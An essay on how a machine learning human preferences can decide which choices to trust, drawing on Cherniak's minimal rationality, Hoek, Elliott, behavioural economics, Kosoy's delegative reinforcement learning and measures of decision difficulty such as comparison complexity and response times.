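Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, answers this question with an argument by elimination. He begins with a successful prediction from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to know where an opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". The opponent runs to the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he knew that she wanted to keep the photograph and believed that fire would destroy it. We make such predictions all the time, and Cherniak remarks that he bets his life on them whenever he steps into a crosswalk.

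Such predictions must rely on some link between people's actions and their beliefs and desires. Cherniak calls an action "apparently appropriate" if it would tend to satisfy the person's desires according to their own beliefs. The walk to the closed café is apparently appropriate because the walker believes the café is open. Someone with false beliefs can therefore fully meet Cherniak's conditions, which concern how well people act on their beliefs.

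The most demanding link is the ideal condition, that a person would undertake every action that is apparently appropriate. Under this condition, Holmes could not have ascribed any beliefs to an opponent who was ever forgetful or careless. People would also have to work out everything that would be useful for them to know. Cherniak's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Many people accepted the axioms of arithmetic and dearly wanted to know whether the conjecture followed from them. In 1981 nobody had been able to work it out, but nobody concluded from this that these people did not really accept the axioms.

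Economists sometimes defend the assumption of perfect rationality by comparing it to the ideal gas model, which is false in detail but close enough to be useful. Cherniak accepts that the assumption is useful for some problems, but for others he compares it to phlogiston, the substance that early chemists wrongly believed burning things gave off. If the best action depends on a problem as hard as Goldbach's conjecture, a person may be no more likely than chance to choose it. Even a creature with the resources of the galaxy could not be perfectly rational. Trying to be would also be irrational, since anyone who checked every consequence of their beliefs would have no time left to eat. Cherniak considers insisting on perfect rationality a petulant refusal to accept that humans are finite.

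The other extreme, which he calls a null condition, requires no rationality at all. On one theory of this type, people believe whatever they would say yes to. A man could then sincerely say that he wants coffee and that the café next door sells it, yet never go there. We could predict his answers but nothing else he does.

Cherniak concludes that we must be using a condition between the two extremes, since we do predict people and could not do so with either one. Under this condition, an agent with a given set of beliefs and desires will try to carry out "some, but not necessarily all" of the actions that are apparently appropriate.

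Cherniak's case against the ideal condition is convincing, but his case against the null condition proves less than it seems to. Predicting behaviour from desires requires a regular connection between the two, but not a rational one. If we knew that somebody always chose the option they liked least, as the anti-greedy planner does, we could predict their choices as reliably as a perfectly rational person's. Thagard and Nisbett similarly argue that an observer can discover which faulty rule of reasoning people follow and predict their conclusions from it. So successful predictions don't by themselves show that people pursue what they want, though Cherniak gives good evidence that we assume they do. Minimal rationality is therefore a normative assumption for a preference learner, although almost everybody would accept it.

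### Why doing some of the right things is not enough

The minimal condition has a loophole, which Cherniak closes with a further requirement. Suppose a creature leaves home every morning and goes to a café, a gym, a library or a park, chosen at random. The probability that it has been to the café at least once within 30 days is

1 − (3/4)^30 = 99.98 percent.

Suppose a creature that behaves at random has attempted some of the actions that a desire for coffee would make appropriate. It has almost certainly been to the gym, the library and the park as well, so we could just as well say it wants exercise, books or fresh air. Given enough time, such a creature will probably qualify as having any beliefs and desires we like.

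Cherniak therefore also requires "negative rationality", meaning that the agent must not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. If the random creature wanted only coffee, about three quarters of its trips would be pointless, which counts against the claim that it wants coffee. Cherniak's minimal condition also covers what an agent would do in other circumstances. If the café moved, someone who wants coffee would go to the new address, whereas the random creature would visit the old one as often as before.

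Negative rationality gives a reason to reject some accounts of a person that the minimal condition alone would allow. On the flipped account, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want, every ordinary slip counts as a success. The person therefore attempts some appropriate actions, which satisfies the minimal condition, and only the enormous number of inappropriate actions counts against the account. Cherniak does not say how many inappropriate actions are too many.

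### Easier and harder inferences

To act on their beliefs, people have to draw conclusions from them. Cherniak describes someone who believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that they are standing below the dam. This person does not want to drown. If they never drew useful conclusions from their beliefs, they would not run, except perhaps on a whim, and we would have no grounds for saying they believed any of this. So Cherniak derives a second condition from the first, which is that an agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that appear useful to it.

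This leaves open which inferences a creature must make. Cherniak answers that we all have a rough theory of which inferences are feasible for human beings, and expect people to make the easier ones more often. From "If it rains, the dam will break", most people can work out that if the dam doesn't break, it hasn't rained. A harder example starts from the premise that there is a guest at the party such that, if that guest dances, every guest will wear a hat. It follows that if every guest dances, every guest will wear a hat, but many people would need a moment to see why.

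How hard an inference is also depends on what a person has in mind at the time. Suppose someone knows that trumpet music makes their landlord angry. If they think of this while playing, they can hardly fail to expect trouble. If they have the fact in memory but don't recall it, the inference is much harder, and failing to make it is much less strange. Cherniak can therefore answer Dennett's question about what should guide our choice of a minimum standard by pointing to the psychology of the particular creature, including how its memory works and which steps it finds hard. Failing to make an inference that would take a human being longer than the universe will last is not a sign of irrationality.

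In a companion paper, *Feasible Inferences* (1981), Cherniak argues that very little of this ordering holds for all possible agents. We could imagine a creature that found the puzzle about the hats trivial but had trouble with the trumpet. An agent must be able to make some inferences, but it need not be able to make any particular one. In this respect, the concept of an agent is like that of a game, which has many typical features but no essential ones.

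A preference learner therefore cannot deduce from the concept of rationality which decisions people find easy. Finding out requires studying people, and the results may not carry over from adults to children or from a rested person to a tired one.

### What makes a step easy

Even for an ordinary adult, it's difficult to define a simple step of reasoning. Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, starts from the idea that minimally rational people believe the direct consequences of what they believe. But those consequences have direct consequences of their own. Suppose Joe believes that a box contains thirteen cartons with a dozen eggs in each. A few simple steps lead from there to the conclusion that it contains 156 eggs, so if Joe automatically took every simple step, he would believe this without doing the sum. For the same reason, he would believe every theorem that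 anyone could prove from what he knows.

Hoek avoids this problem by counting a consequence as direct only if it takes no effort, because any number of effortless steps is still effortless. For example, someone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped already believes that tigers are striped. But it is not obvious which other consequences are effortless. Anyone who believes that it is 8:30 pm presumably also believes that it is evening, though the second belief does not follow from the first by logical form alone.

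A common theory of belief makes the problem worse by treating a belief as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Two statements that are true in exactly the same worlds then express the same belief. If A implies B, then A is true in exactly the same worlds as "A and B", so anyone who believes A also believes "A and B". If getting from "A and B" to B takes no effort, neither does getting from A to B. Every conclusion that follows from a single premise would then be as easy to draw as the one about the tigers.

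Hoek proposes instead that a belief is an answer to a particular question. A question divides up the possibilities, with one cell for each complete answer. "What is the date?" has 365 cells in an ordinary year, and "What month is it?" has 12, each of which is a bundle of dates. In general,

question R is part of question Q if every cell of R is made up of whole cells of Q.

One belief is a direct consequence of another if it follows logically from the other and answers part of the same question. Someone who believes the date is 13 March therefore believes it is March. King William believed in the eighteenth century that England could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but he did not believe this, because it answers a question he had never asked and could not have understood.

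On this account, people have to ask further questions to reach further conclusions, and Hoek identifies three obstacles to doing so. One is that they may lack the concepts, as King William did. Another is that the question may be too big. A visitor to a city may know the way from the hotel to the square, from the square to the museum and from the museum to a restaurant, but be unable to find a short way back, because that requires a view of the whole city at once. London taxi drivers train for three or four years to acquire such a view, and the training measurably enlarges part of the brain.

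The remaining obstacle is that people may not think of the right question. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? In a study by Toplak and Stanovich, 86 percent of participants said there was not enough information to tell. But the answer is yes, because Kate is either married or unmarried. If she is married, Jack is an unmarried person looking at a married one. If she is unmarried, she is looking at George, who is married. Hoek thinks all the participants could have considered both cases if somebody had suggested it. They may have overlooked whether Kate was married, or assumed it was pointless to ask because nobody had told them the answer.

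Someone who walks to a café on a public holiday could have worked out that it might be closed, and would have done so at once if the question had come up. An observer could call that inference easy, because it takes no effort once somebody points it out, or hard, because most people in a hurry won't think of it. These two readings lead to opposite conclusions about whether the walk shows what the person wanted.

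Hoek's definition of a direct consequence is precise, but to apply it, an observer must know which questions a person has asked, and choices don't usually reveal that. He also leaves open how to measure the difficulty of asking a new question.

Hoek's account helps with Davidson's puzzle about circular preferences. Hoek describes somebody who believes that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob is taller than Cob, and Cob is taller than Hob. Each belief makes sense as an answer to its own question, and no two contradict each other. The contradiction appears only when the person considers all three heights together. In the same way, somebody who compares flats two at a time could come to prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Cherniak thinks Davidson was wrong to rule out such preferences, because inconsistent preferences are often the best explanation of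 what people say and do. People recall different beliefs in different situations, so they may never have the conflicting ones in mind at the same time.

### A reward function for an irrational person

A person can have preferences without having a reward function, because no set of numbers can match preferences that run in a circle, like those of the shopper with the apples and oranges. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, asks what conditions someone's preferences must meet for such numbers to exist. In the standard theorems of this kind from economics and philosophy, if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is only one way to describe that person as maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by how likely the person thinks they are. But these theorems are about people who never violate the laws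 of probability and who see every logical consequence of what they believe.

Elliott gets by with much less, by looking only at simple gambles with two outcomes. Take a gamble that pays A if some statement P is true and B if it is not. Its utility is

U(gamble) = Cr(P) × U(A) + (1 − Cr(P)) × U(B),

where Cr(P) is the person's credence in P, meaning how confident they are that it is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Elliott recovers the numbers from the person's preferences in three steps, following a method that Frank Ramsey devised in the 1920s.

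1. Find a statement that the person considers as likely as not. Suppose they prefer cake to fruit, but don't care whether they get cake on heads and fruit on tails or the other way round. Their credence in heads must then be 1/2.
2. Use the coin to compare differences in utility. Suppose they would rather have "cake on heads, water on tails" than "fruit on heads, bread on tails". Then U(cake) + U(water) is greater than U(fruit) + U(bread), so the step from fruit to cake is worth more to them than the step from water to bread. Enough comparisons like this fix the whole scale, apart from its zero point and its unit.
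3. Use the scale to measure other credences. Set the utility of cake at 1 and that of fruit at 0. If a gamble that pays cake if it rains and fruit if it doesn't is worth 0.75 to the person, their credence in rain is 0.75.

Almost nothing in this procedure requires the credences to be sensible. In one of Elliott's examples, an agent has a credence of 0.75 in one statement but only 0.25 in a weaker statement that follows from it, like someone who thinks rain is likely but "rain or snow" is unlikely. The theorem still assigns this agent a single set of credences, and utilities that are unique except for the choice of scale.

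The axiom Elliott considers least plausible requires a person to be perfectly consistent across all gambles on the same event. Suppose somebody values a gamble on rain halfway between its two prizes when the prizes are holidays, but only a quarter of the way from the worse prize to the better when they are drinks. No single credence in rain fits both valuations. Without the axiom, the theorem yields a range, here from 1/4 to 1/2, which Elliott interprets as a limit on what the person's credence could be. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth, 2023) later presented another theorem for measuring the credences of partly irrational agents from weak assumptions about their rationality.

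Elliott's result shows that a person can be wildly inconsistent in most respects and still have definite wants of definite strengths. But a preference learner must still assume some rationality. To conclude that the numbers are the person's real credences and utilities, it has to assume that the person evaluates simple gambles by their expected utility, or comes close. Elliott thinks this is often true of people who have time to reflect and are not drunk, drugged or anxious, but less so as the options get more complicated. Like Cherniak, he relies on people doing better when the task is easier.

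The theorem also starts from preferences, which Elliott regards as mental states distinct from the choices they cause. A learner that sees only choices must first infer the preferences. And Elliott needs to know which statements the person takes to imply which others. He considers including only implications that would be obvious to anyone, but admits that he does not know how to spell out what "obvious" means.

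### Which choices to believe

Suppose we know that someone is minimally rational, and we see them take fruit on six evenings and cake on four. They may want to be healthy and have given in to temptation on the four evenings. They may want cake and have been too embarrassed to take it on the other six. Or they may have wanted what they took each time. On each account, the person attempts some of the actions that their desires make appropriate. Requiring more than half of a person's actions to be appropriate would exclude the second account, but Cherniak's condition would not help us decide between the other two. An assistant acting on the first account would keep the cake out of sight, while one acting on the third would offer both foods.

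Cherniak did not mean the condition to settle this. He distinguishes the inferences people must make to have beliefs at all from the larger set they ought to make, which includes every inference that is both feasible for them and apparently useful. People can fall short of the second standard every day and still meet the first. An observer needs the second standard to recognise their mistakes, but applying it requires knowing what would be useful to them, which depends on what they want. Holmes could infer his opponent's actions from her desires because he already knew that she wanted to keep the photograph. A preference learner has to infer desires from actions, and the condition's "some, but not necessarily all" does not specify which actions to start from.

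The theory of feasible inferences is more promising because it comes in degrees. If people are more likely to get things right when little thought is necessary, then choices that need little thought should be better evidence of what they want than choices that need a lot. The easy-decision rule turns this into a policy for what to count as evidence.

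## The proposal to trust only easy decisions

The easy-decision rule began as a comment on Christiano's essay on the easy goal inference problem. The commenter suggested that a preference learner should treat people as optimisers with limited computing power, who get trivial problems right and have no idea about sufficiently hard ones. The commenter's proposed model was AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that makes the best choices it can find with programs of limited length and running time.

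Suppose someone can shoot off their own foot and declines. The decision is trivial, so the learner infers that this person values having feet. Now suppose the same person must say whether a very distant digit of pi is even, with the loss of a foot as the penalty for a wrong answer, and they get it wrong. Nobody can work out such a digit in their head, so the learner attributes the error to a lack of computing power. A learner that assumed perfect choice would infer that the person prefers to lose a foot when asked a maths question.

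### From a comment to a rule

In its strict form, the rule is that

if decision D is easy for the chooser, who takes option a, then R(a) ≥ R(b) for every other option b in D.

From a hard decision, the learner infers nothing. The commenter's own claim was milder, that choices in more understandable situations are stronger evidence of a person's goals. The noisy-rationality formula can express this if the rationality parameter is allowed to vary with the decision:

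P(a) = exp(β(D) × R(a)) / Σ exp(β(D) × R(b)).

The value of β(D) is high for an easy decision and zero for a hopeless one. When it is zero, the person is equally likely to give either answer to the question about pi, however much they want to keep the foot. A learner that applies Bayes's rule to the answer therefore doesn't change its beliefs.

With a single β for all decisions, the same answers mislead it badly. A complete policy includes the person's answers to 100 questions of this kind, though nobody has enough feet to ask them all. Say that 50 are right, and let d be the value of keeping the foot minus the value of losing it. The formula gives

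P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)),

which is one half only if β × d is zero. If the learner believes that β is above zero, it has to conclude that d is zero and the person doesn't care about the foot.

Adding easy decisions doesn't fully fix this. Suppose the person also declines to shoot their foot in 100 direct choices. The learner now has 200 choices, 150 of which keep the foot. In the best fit, β × d is about 1.1 and the person would shoot their own foot one time in four. The easy-decision rule discards the answers about pi and keeps the 100 direct choices.

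A hard decision can come with an easy one, such as whether to play the game at all. If the person chose to play when they could have refused, or offered all their savings to get out, the learner can count that as evidence about their preferences, because people can see that guessing is dangerous without doing any mathematics.

Christiano agreed that a learner should model people as having limited cognitive resources, but said "the question is how". The commenter then sketched an answer in which the learner would start with a prior probability for every combination of a utility function and a limited optimisation algorithm, and update it as it watched the person. The prior would favour simple utility functions, and it would favour fast, roughly correct algorithms over slow or totally defective ones. The commenter admitted that a lot of "magic" was happening in this prior. Christiano answered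 that removing the magic was the open problem, and that he was pessimistic about it.

He seems to be right about where the difficulty lies. The commenter's prior includes P(p), the probability of each planner, which a learner cannot infer from behaviour. Calling an algorithm "roughly correct" also presupposes a standard of correctness, so the proposal contains a normative assumption. The assumption is mild, but AIXI-tl is probably the wrong standard. The commenter expected AIXI-tl to make different mistakes from people, and Cherniak's argument that different kinds of creature find different inferences easy supports this.

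### What makes a decision easy

The choice about the foot is easy in three ways at once. One option is far better than the other, it takes almost no computation to see which, and nothing the person cares about speaks for the worse one. These can come apart:

| Decision | Large difference in value | Little computation | All criteria agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to shoot your own foot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
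| A distant digit of pi, with the foot at stake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two cups of coffee at the same price, one slightly fuller | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cake or fruit, for someone who cares about taste and health | Depends on the person | Yes | No |

Under noisy rationality with a single β, the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in value between the options. The model therefore fails on the pi example, where the stakes are the same as in the direct choice and only the computation is harder.

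Agreement among criteria matters because some people may have no single scale of value. In one toy model, an irrational agent knows exactly what each action leads to but has three separate rankings of the outcomes. If one option beats the others on at least two rankings, the agent takes it. Otherwise it picks at random from all the options.

Suppose the rankings are for taste, health and price:

- taste: cake, fruit, bread
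- health: fruit, bread, cake
- price: bread, cake, fruit.

The agent compares two foods on three criteria and takes the one that wins on more of them. It takes cake over fruit because cake wins on taste and price. It also takes fruit over bread, and bread over cake. Each choice requires little computation, but together they form a cycle, so no reward function fits all three. A learner that trusted every choice requiring little computation would have to accept them all.

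The learner would do better to trust only unanimous votes. Suppose we add a mouldy slice of cake at a higher price. All three rankings put it below the fresh slice, so it is a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Whatever else the learner concludes about this agent, it shouldn't serve mouldy cake when it could serve fresh. But with all four foods on the table, no option wins, and the agent picks the mouldy slice a quarter of the time. So the learner should trust a choice only when the whole decision is easy, not just the comparison between two of the options.

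Walasek and Brown (2023) give a reason to think that people resemble this agent. They argue that we can compare options only with respect to particular values, which change with our goals and moods, and that there is no universal scale behind them. If so, Arrow's impossibility theorem, which limits how several voters' rankings can be combined into one, also limits how rational a single person can be. On this view, "a large difference in value" has no clear meaning when these values conflict, but it is still clear what it means for them to agree.

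### Choices that economists distrust

Governments and employers design pension schemes around what people seem to want, so economists have a practical reason to ask which choices reflect people's actual interests. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that explain people's behaviour from those that represent their actual interests. They take a ten-year-old's choice of chocolate over vanilla ice cream at face value. They are more doubtful about a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares, since workers surveyed rate such shares, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund.

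They list five conditions under which choices are likely to mislead: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. Complexity is the closest to the commenter's idea. American savers could choose among 8,454 mutual funds at the end of 2005, and every ten funds added to an employer's plan was associated with a drop in participation of 1.5 to 2 percentage points. When two firms let workers join by accepting a ready-made option, while keeping all the others available, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points.

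Passive choice is a harder case for the easy-decision rule, because leaving a form unsigned takes almost no thought. At four companies, between 25 and 43 percent of new workers had joined the savings plan after six months if they had to sign up for it. When the companies enrolled everyone who did not opt out, between 86 and 96 percent were in the plan. Most of these workers can't have been revealing a firm preference in both cases. A choice may take no effort because it needs none, or because the person hasn't really made it, and the learner should rely only on choices of the first kind. One remedy is to require people to decide. When a firm told new employees to say yes or no within 30 days, about 95 percent did so, and the enrolment rate was between the rates under the two defaults.

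Decisions a person makes at different times can conflict even when each is easy to compute. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who counts everything later than today at half its value. An investment costs 4 and pays 6 one period later. Well in advance, both amounts are halved, so the investment is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and the person plans to make it. On the day, only the payoff is halved, so the investment is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the person backs out.

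Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define what is better for a person directly from the person's choices, without treating those choices as clues to an underlying objective. Roughly, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Where people's choices conflict, the framework does not rank the options, so it would leave the investment undecided. Some economists trust the earlier decision because the person made it away from temptation, while others trust the later one because people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices alone cannot settle which decision to trust.

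They do allow economists to delete "suspect" choices, in which the person was wrong about what the options were. For example, an American visitor to Britain looks left, steps into the street and is hit by a car coming from the right. In another example, someone chooses one product after hearing both described aloud, but a different one when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, making the text hard to read, we will trust the choice based on the spoken description. On this account, a mistake is a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in other situations. The person misunderstood the options, but may have chosen perfectly well given what they believed.

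This describes the pi case well. The person wrongly thinks that "even" is the answer that saves the foot. If we count that answer, they chose to lose a foot when they could have kept it, so we can no longer conclude that keeping the foot is better. If we delete the answer as suspect, we can. Deleting choices can only settle more comparisons between options. That makes deletion tempting, so Bernheim and Rangel want evidence for it from outside the choices. For doubtful cases, they suggest checking how much the conclusions depend on the deletion.

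They also consider a "simplicity criterion", which would favour one-off choices between two options because people may process information better when a choice is straightforward. They object that such choices can form a cycle, as the agent with three rankings shows.

### An adviser who avoids disasters

Another weak assumption about human competence comes from learning theory. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies a machine that must learn how its world works but could fall into a trap, a state it can never recover from. In the simplest case, the machine has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 every round and one that leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the machine doesn't know which is which, no learning method can guarantee a good result, because the machine can find out only by pressing one.

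Kosoy lets the machine hand any decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The adviser is "ε-sane" if, in every situation, two conditions hold:

1. The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
2. The adviser takes an optimal action with a probability greater than ε, which may be small.

With such an adviser, the machine can solve the two-button problem by delegating once, because a sane adviser never presses the fatal button. In more complicated worlds, it keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It acts alone only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise delegates. Kosoy proves that if the machine plans over a period 16 times as long, the limit on how often it needs help only doubles, and the limit on its average regret per round halves.

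These two conditions resemble Cherniak's minimal and negative rationality, but they also specify how many inappropriate actions are too many. Even one is too many if it does permanent harm, but otherwise an adviser can take almost any number of them. If ten buttons are all harmless, even an adviser who presses them at random is sane for any ε below one tenth.

A machine can learn from such a poor adviser only because it sees the rewards itself, which a preference learner does not. Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers the case in which only the adviser knows the reward. The adviser must then be approximately rational all the time, and more likely to take the best action than any other. Someone who chooses by the noisy-rationality formula would meet this requirement, but being sane would not be enough. So the weaker assumption is enough for a machine to avoid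 traps, but not for it to learn what people want.

Even then, the guarantee is relative to the adviser's beliefs, which may be wrong. If a person walks to a closed café thinking it is open, a machine that learned from them would do as well as possible judged by their mistaken belief about the opening hours.

Most people also can't meet the standard of mere sanity. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* concedes that the assumption is unrealistic, because the adviser must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. The person who has to name a digit of pi isn't sane in Kosoy's sense, since they lose a foot on half of their answers. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* makes a similar objection to another version of the scheme, which needs people with good habits such as accurately judging their chances of success. Some high-stakes, irreversible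 decisions are among the hardest that people face.

### Which explanations the rule excludes

Theorem 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann, that every reward function fits every policy, depends on placing no restrictions on the planner. The easy-decision rule restricts the planner by requiring it, in easy decisions, to choose an option that the reward function ranks highest.

This rule excludes the flipped account. Suppose that keeping the foot is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. The flipped values are −1 and 0, so a person who declines to shoot has picked the worse option in an easy decision, which the rule forbids. A single easy decision with a definite preference behind it therefore excludes a complete flip, but not a partial one. For example, a person could want to keep their feet and also want cities to be as unpleasant as possible, but fail to make them so because city planning is hard. The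 rule permits this account because it allows any planner for hard decisions, including one that reliably gets them backwards.

A reward of zero for everything also satisfies the rule, because a person who is indifferent between all options never picks a worse one. The learner must also assume that at least some easy choices express a real preference. For the same reason, Afriat's theorem about shoppers needs a similar condition, that more is always better.

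The greedy account is still consistent with all of this. Its reward function amounts to "do what I did", so it gives 1 for keeping the foot in the direct choice and 1 for the wrong answer in the question about pi. On this account the person never makes a mistake. The rule allows this because it requires people to be right about easy decisions but not to be wrong about hard ones. An assistant that accepted this account would help the person give the wrong answer even if it had computed the correct digit.

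To exclude it, the learner needs a further assumption about how preferences generalise. If a lost foot is equally bad however it came to be lost, the direct choice fixes its value, and the wrong answer about pi has to be a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel meet the same problem in economics. If every feature of a situation counts as part of the option, they point out, each option occurs in only one decision, and past choices offer little guidance about any other. They suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the option, whereas "chosen by me, on Tuesday" would change, so it belongs to the circumstances of choosing. By this test, the maths question is part of the circumstances, and losing a foot after it is the same outcome as losing a foot any other way.

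The test works well here, but Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line in different places. They count hunger as part of what a person experiences, so the value of a meal can vary with appetite. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* raises a deeper difficulty. Psychologists have found that people often construct their preferences as they make a decision, and Kim argues that this seriously challenges the traditional view that all of a rational person's beliefs and desires must fit together. People are unlikely to construct a new attitude to their feet each time, but they may well do so with pension funds. In that case, the preference behind an easy choice between two funds may not apply to a hard choice among 8,454.

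Simplicity may not supply the missing assumption, even though one value for feet is simpler than a separate value for every situation in which someone might lose one. *Toy model of preference, bias and extra information* argues that an account in which people are fully rational looks clearly more complicated than one with a bias only after we add assumptions that we share as human beings and barely notice. The more situations we include, the better the fully rational account does by comparison, because it doesn't have to explain each departure from rationality.

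Suppose preferences carry over between situations. The learner can then infer that this person wants to keep their feet, and probably that they prefer fresh cake to mouldy. It still can't infer whether they would accept a longer commute for a larger flat, let alone how they would want a machine to design a city. Easy decisions tend not to require people to trade much off, so they carry less information about trade-offs.

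### Whether the rule is circular

Calling the choice about the foot easy because feet are so valuable assumes what the learner was trying to find out. Relying on agreement among criteria has the same problem, because we have to know what someone cares about before we can tell whether the criteria agree. Counting computation doesn't avoid the problem either, because how much computation a decision needs depends on the person's goal. The question about pi is very hard for someone who wants to save their foot but easy for someone who just enjoys saying "even".

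The commenter's proposal contains a partial reply, since it has the learner judge goals and limits together. For each possible goal, the learner can ask how hard the decision would be for someone with that goal, and how they would then behave. Suppose the person answers ten questions about pi and says "even" five times. If they enjoyed saying "even" and slipped once in a hundred times, the probability of this particular sequence of answers would be

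0.99^5 × 0.01^5, or about 1 in 10 billion.

If they were guessing, the probability would be (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. The evidence therefore favours guessing by a factor of about ten million. Someone trying to lose the foot would also have to guess, but the direct choice rules out that goal.

So the learner doesn't need to know the goal in advance. But the goal "do what I did" still fits all of the person's behaviour, since for someone with that goal every decision is easy and every choice is right. This reply therefore works only if we first assume something about how preferences generalise.

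*Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes another approach, which is to count an influence on somebody's choices as a bias only if that person would endorse calling it one. Many people would agree that a prejudice is a bias, for example, or their habit of putting things off. The approach also lets people revise their principles. Somebody may believe that their choice shouldn't depend on what else is on offer, yet take the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy. On reflection, they would keep the choice and make an exception to the principle.

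But a machine can influence what people endorse by choosing which questions to ask. The essay suggests limiting the machine to behaviour it could not have influenced, such as the person's conduct over the past year, though people will not have considered most of the relevant questions in that time. Bernheim and Rangel also object that choices about choices are themselves choices. If two of them conflict, we need a third to decide between them, and there is no natural place to stop.

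We could also test whether the person sticks to an answer. According to *Toy model 6: rationality and partial preferences*, a preference seems much weaker if it changes with the order of the evidence or the time available for thought. An observer can check this without knowing which answer is right. But a person's guesses about pi will vary from one occasion to the next even though their wish to keep the foot is as strong as ever. Answers may be unstable because the person hardly cares, or because they care a great deal and can't work out what to do. A learner that always treated instability as a sign of weak preference would repeat the error of noisy rationality.

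Evidence from outside the choice avoids the circularity better. In the dark room example, we can reject the choice that relied on written information even if we have no idea which product the person would like. An ophthalmologist's certificate that the person was blind would also justify rejecting it. Beshears and colleagues suggest asking people how confident they are, and report that investors who chose index funds with low fees were more confident than those who chose expensive ones. A preference learner would need this kind of evidence about people's thinking as well as their sight, such as how long they took to decide.

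## Measuring how hard a decision is

An observer can measure how hard a decision was by examining the options, timing the person, or asking how sure they are. The easy-decision rule needs such a measure, preferably one that doesn't require already knowing what the person wants.

### Trade-offs between the options

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, start from the idea that two options are hard to compare when each is better in some ways and worse in others. They measure how easy the comparison is by a ratio,

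ease = |U(x) − U(y)| / Σ |w_k × (x_k − y_k)|,

where U is the total value of an option, x_k and y_k are the two options' amounts of feature k, and w_k is the weight the person gives to that feature. The top of the fraction is the difference that remains after advantages and disadvantages have cancelled out. The bottom adds up the same differences without letting them cancel. If every difference favours the same option, the other one is a dominated option and the ratio is 1. If the advantages and disadvantages balance exactly, it is 0.

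An earlier draft, *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (2024), has an example with phone plans, for a customer who uses 12 gigabytes of data a month:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.50 | $4.45 | $63.90 |
| B | $11.00 | $3.35 | $51.20 |
| C | $32.00 | $1.60 | $51.20 |

Plans B and C both cost $12.70 less than A. Plan B adds $0.50 to the fee and takes $13.20 off the data charges, so the ratio for A and B is 12.70 / 13.70, or 0.93. Plan C adds $21.50 to the fee and takes $34.20 off the data charges, so the ratio for A and C is 12.70 / 55.70, or 0.23. Most of us can see at a glance that B is better than A, but we have to do some arithmetic to see that C is.

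Noisy rationality with a single β gives a customer the same chance of rejecting A in both cases, because the saving is the same. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the chance depends on the ratio. With the curve they use in their simulations, the customer picks B over A 86 percent of the time, but C over A only 56 percent.

Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on phone plans with two to four features. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and could earn a bonus that grew with the money saved, so the researchers knew the right answer to each of the 662 problems. Some problems came up twice, and participants contradicted themselves about 5 percent of the time when one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often when the ratio was lowest. The relationship stayed the same when the researchers controlled for the amount saved, so carelessness about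 small savings does not fully explain it. They found the same pattern for delayed payments. In a collection of more than a million choices between lotteries, inconsistency rose from 16 to nearly 30 percent as the ratio fell.

But we need the weights to calculate the ratio. A customer who uses only one gigabyte a month pays $14.95 on plan A and $33.60 on plan C, so A is now the better plan, and the ratio rises to 0.77. The choice between A and C is therefore hard for one customer and fairly easy for another, and an observer who doesn't know how much data a customer uses can't tell how hard the choice is for them. This is the circularity objection again. Dominance largely avoids it. If B's fee were also $10.50, we could see that B was better than A by knowing only that people like to pay less.

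For other pairs, Shubatt and Yang prove that enough choices would determine both the weights and the curve that links the ratio to mistakes. A learner could therefore estimate preferences and difficulty together. But the proof relies on their model, in which people pick the better of two options more often than the worse. The model allows for any amount of confusion but not for a consistent error, such as always overlooking the data charge. It also treats all dominated options as equally obvious, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Some people buy phone plans and health insurance that are worse than another available plan whatever happens.

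### The time a choice takes

We can time a decision without knowing anything about the person's tastes. To interpret the result, psychologists commonly use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between x and y gathers evidence until they have enough:

evidence at time t = v × t + random noise.

Here v is how much more the person values x than y. They choose x if the evidence reaches a threshold b, and y if it reaches −b. When v is large, the evidence heads straight for one threshold. When v is close to zero, it wanders, so close calls take longer and more often go wrong. The model gives

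P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)) and average time = (b / v) × tanh(bv),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as bv grows.

The first formula is noisy rationality with β = 2b. Developers who train language models on people's comparisons already use it as the Bradley–Terry model, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that the diffusion model reduces to it exactly if we ignore response times. In the diffusion model, the rationality parameter β measures how much evidence a person wants before choosing.

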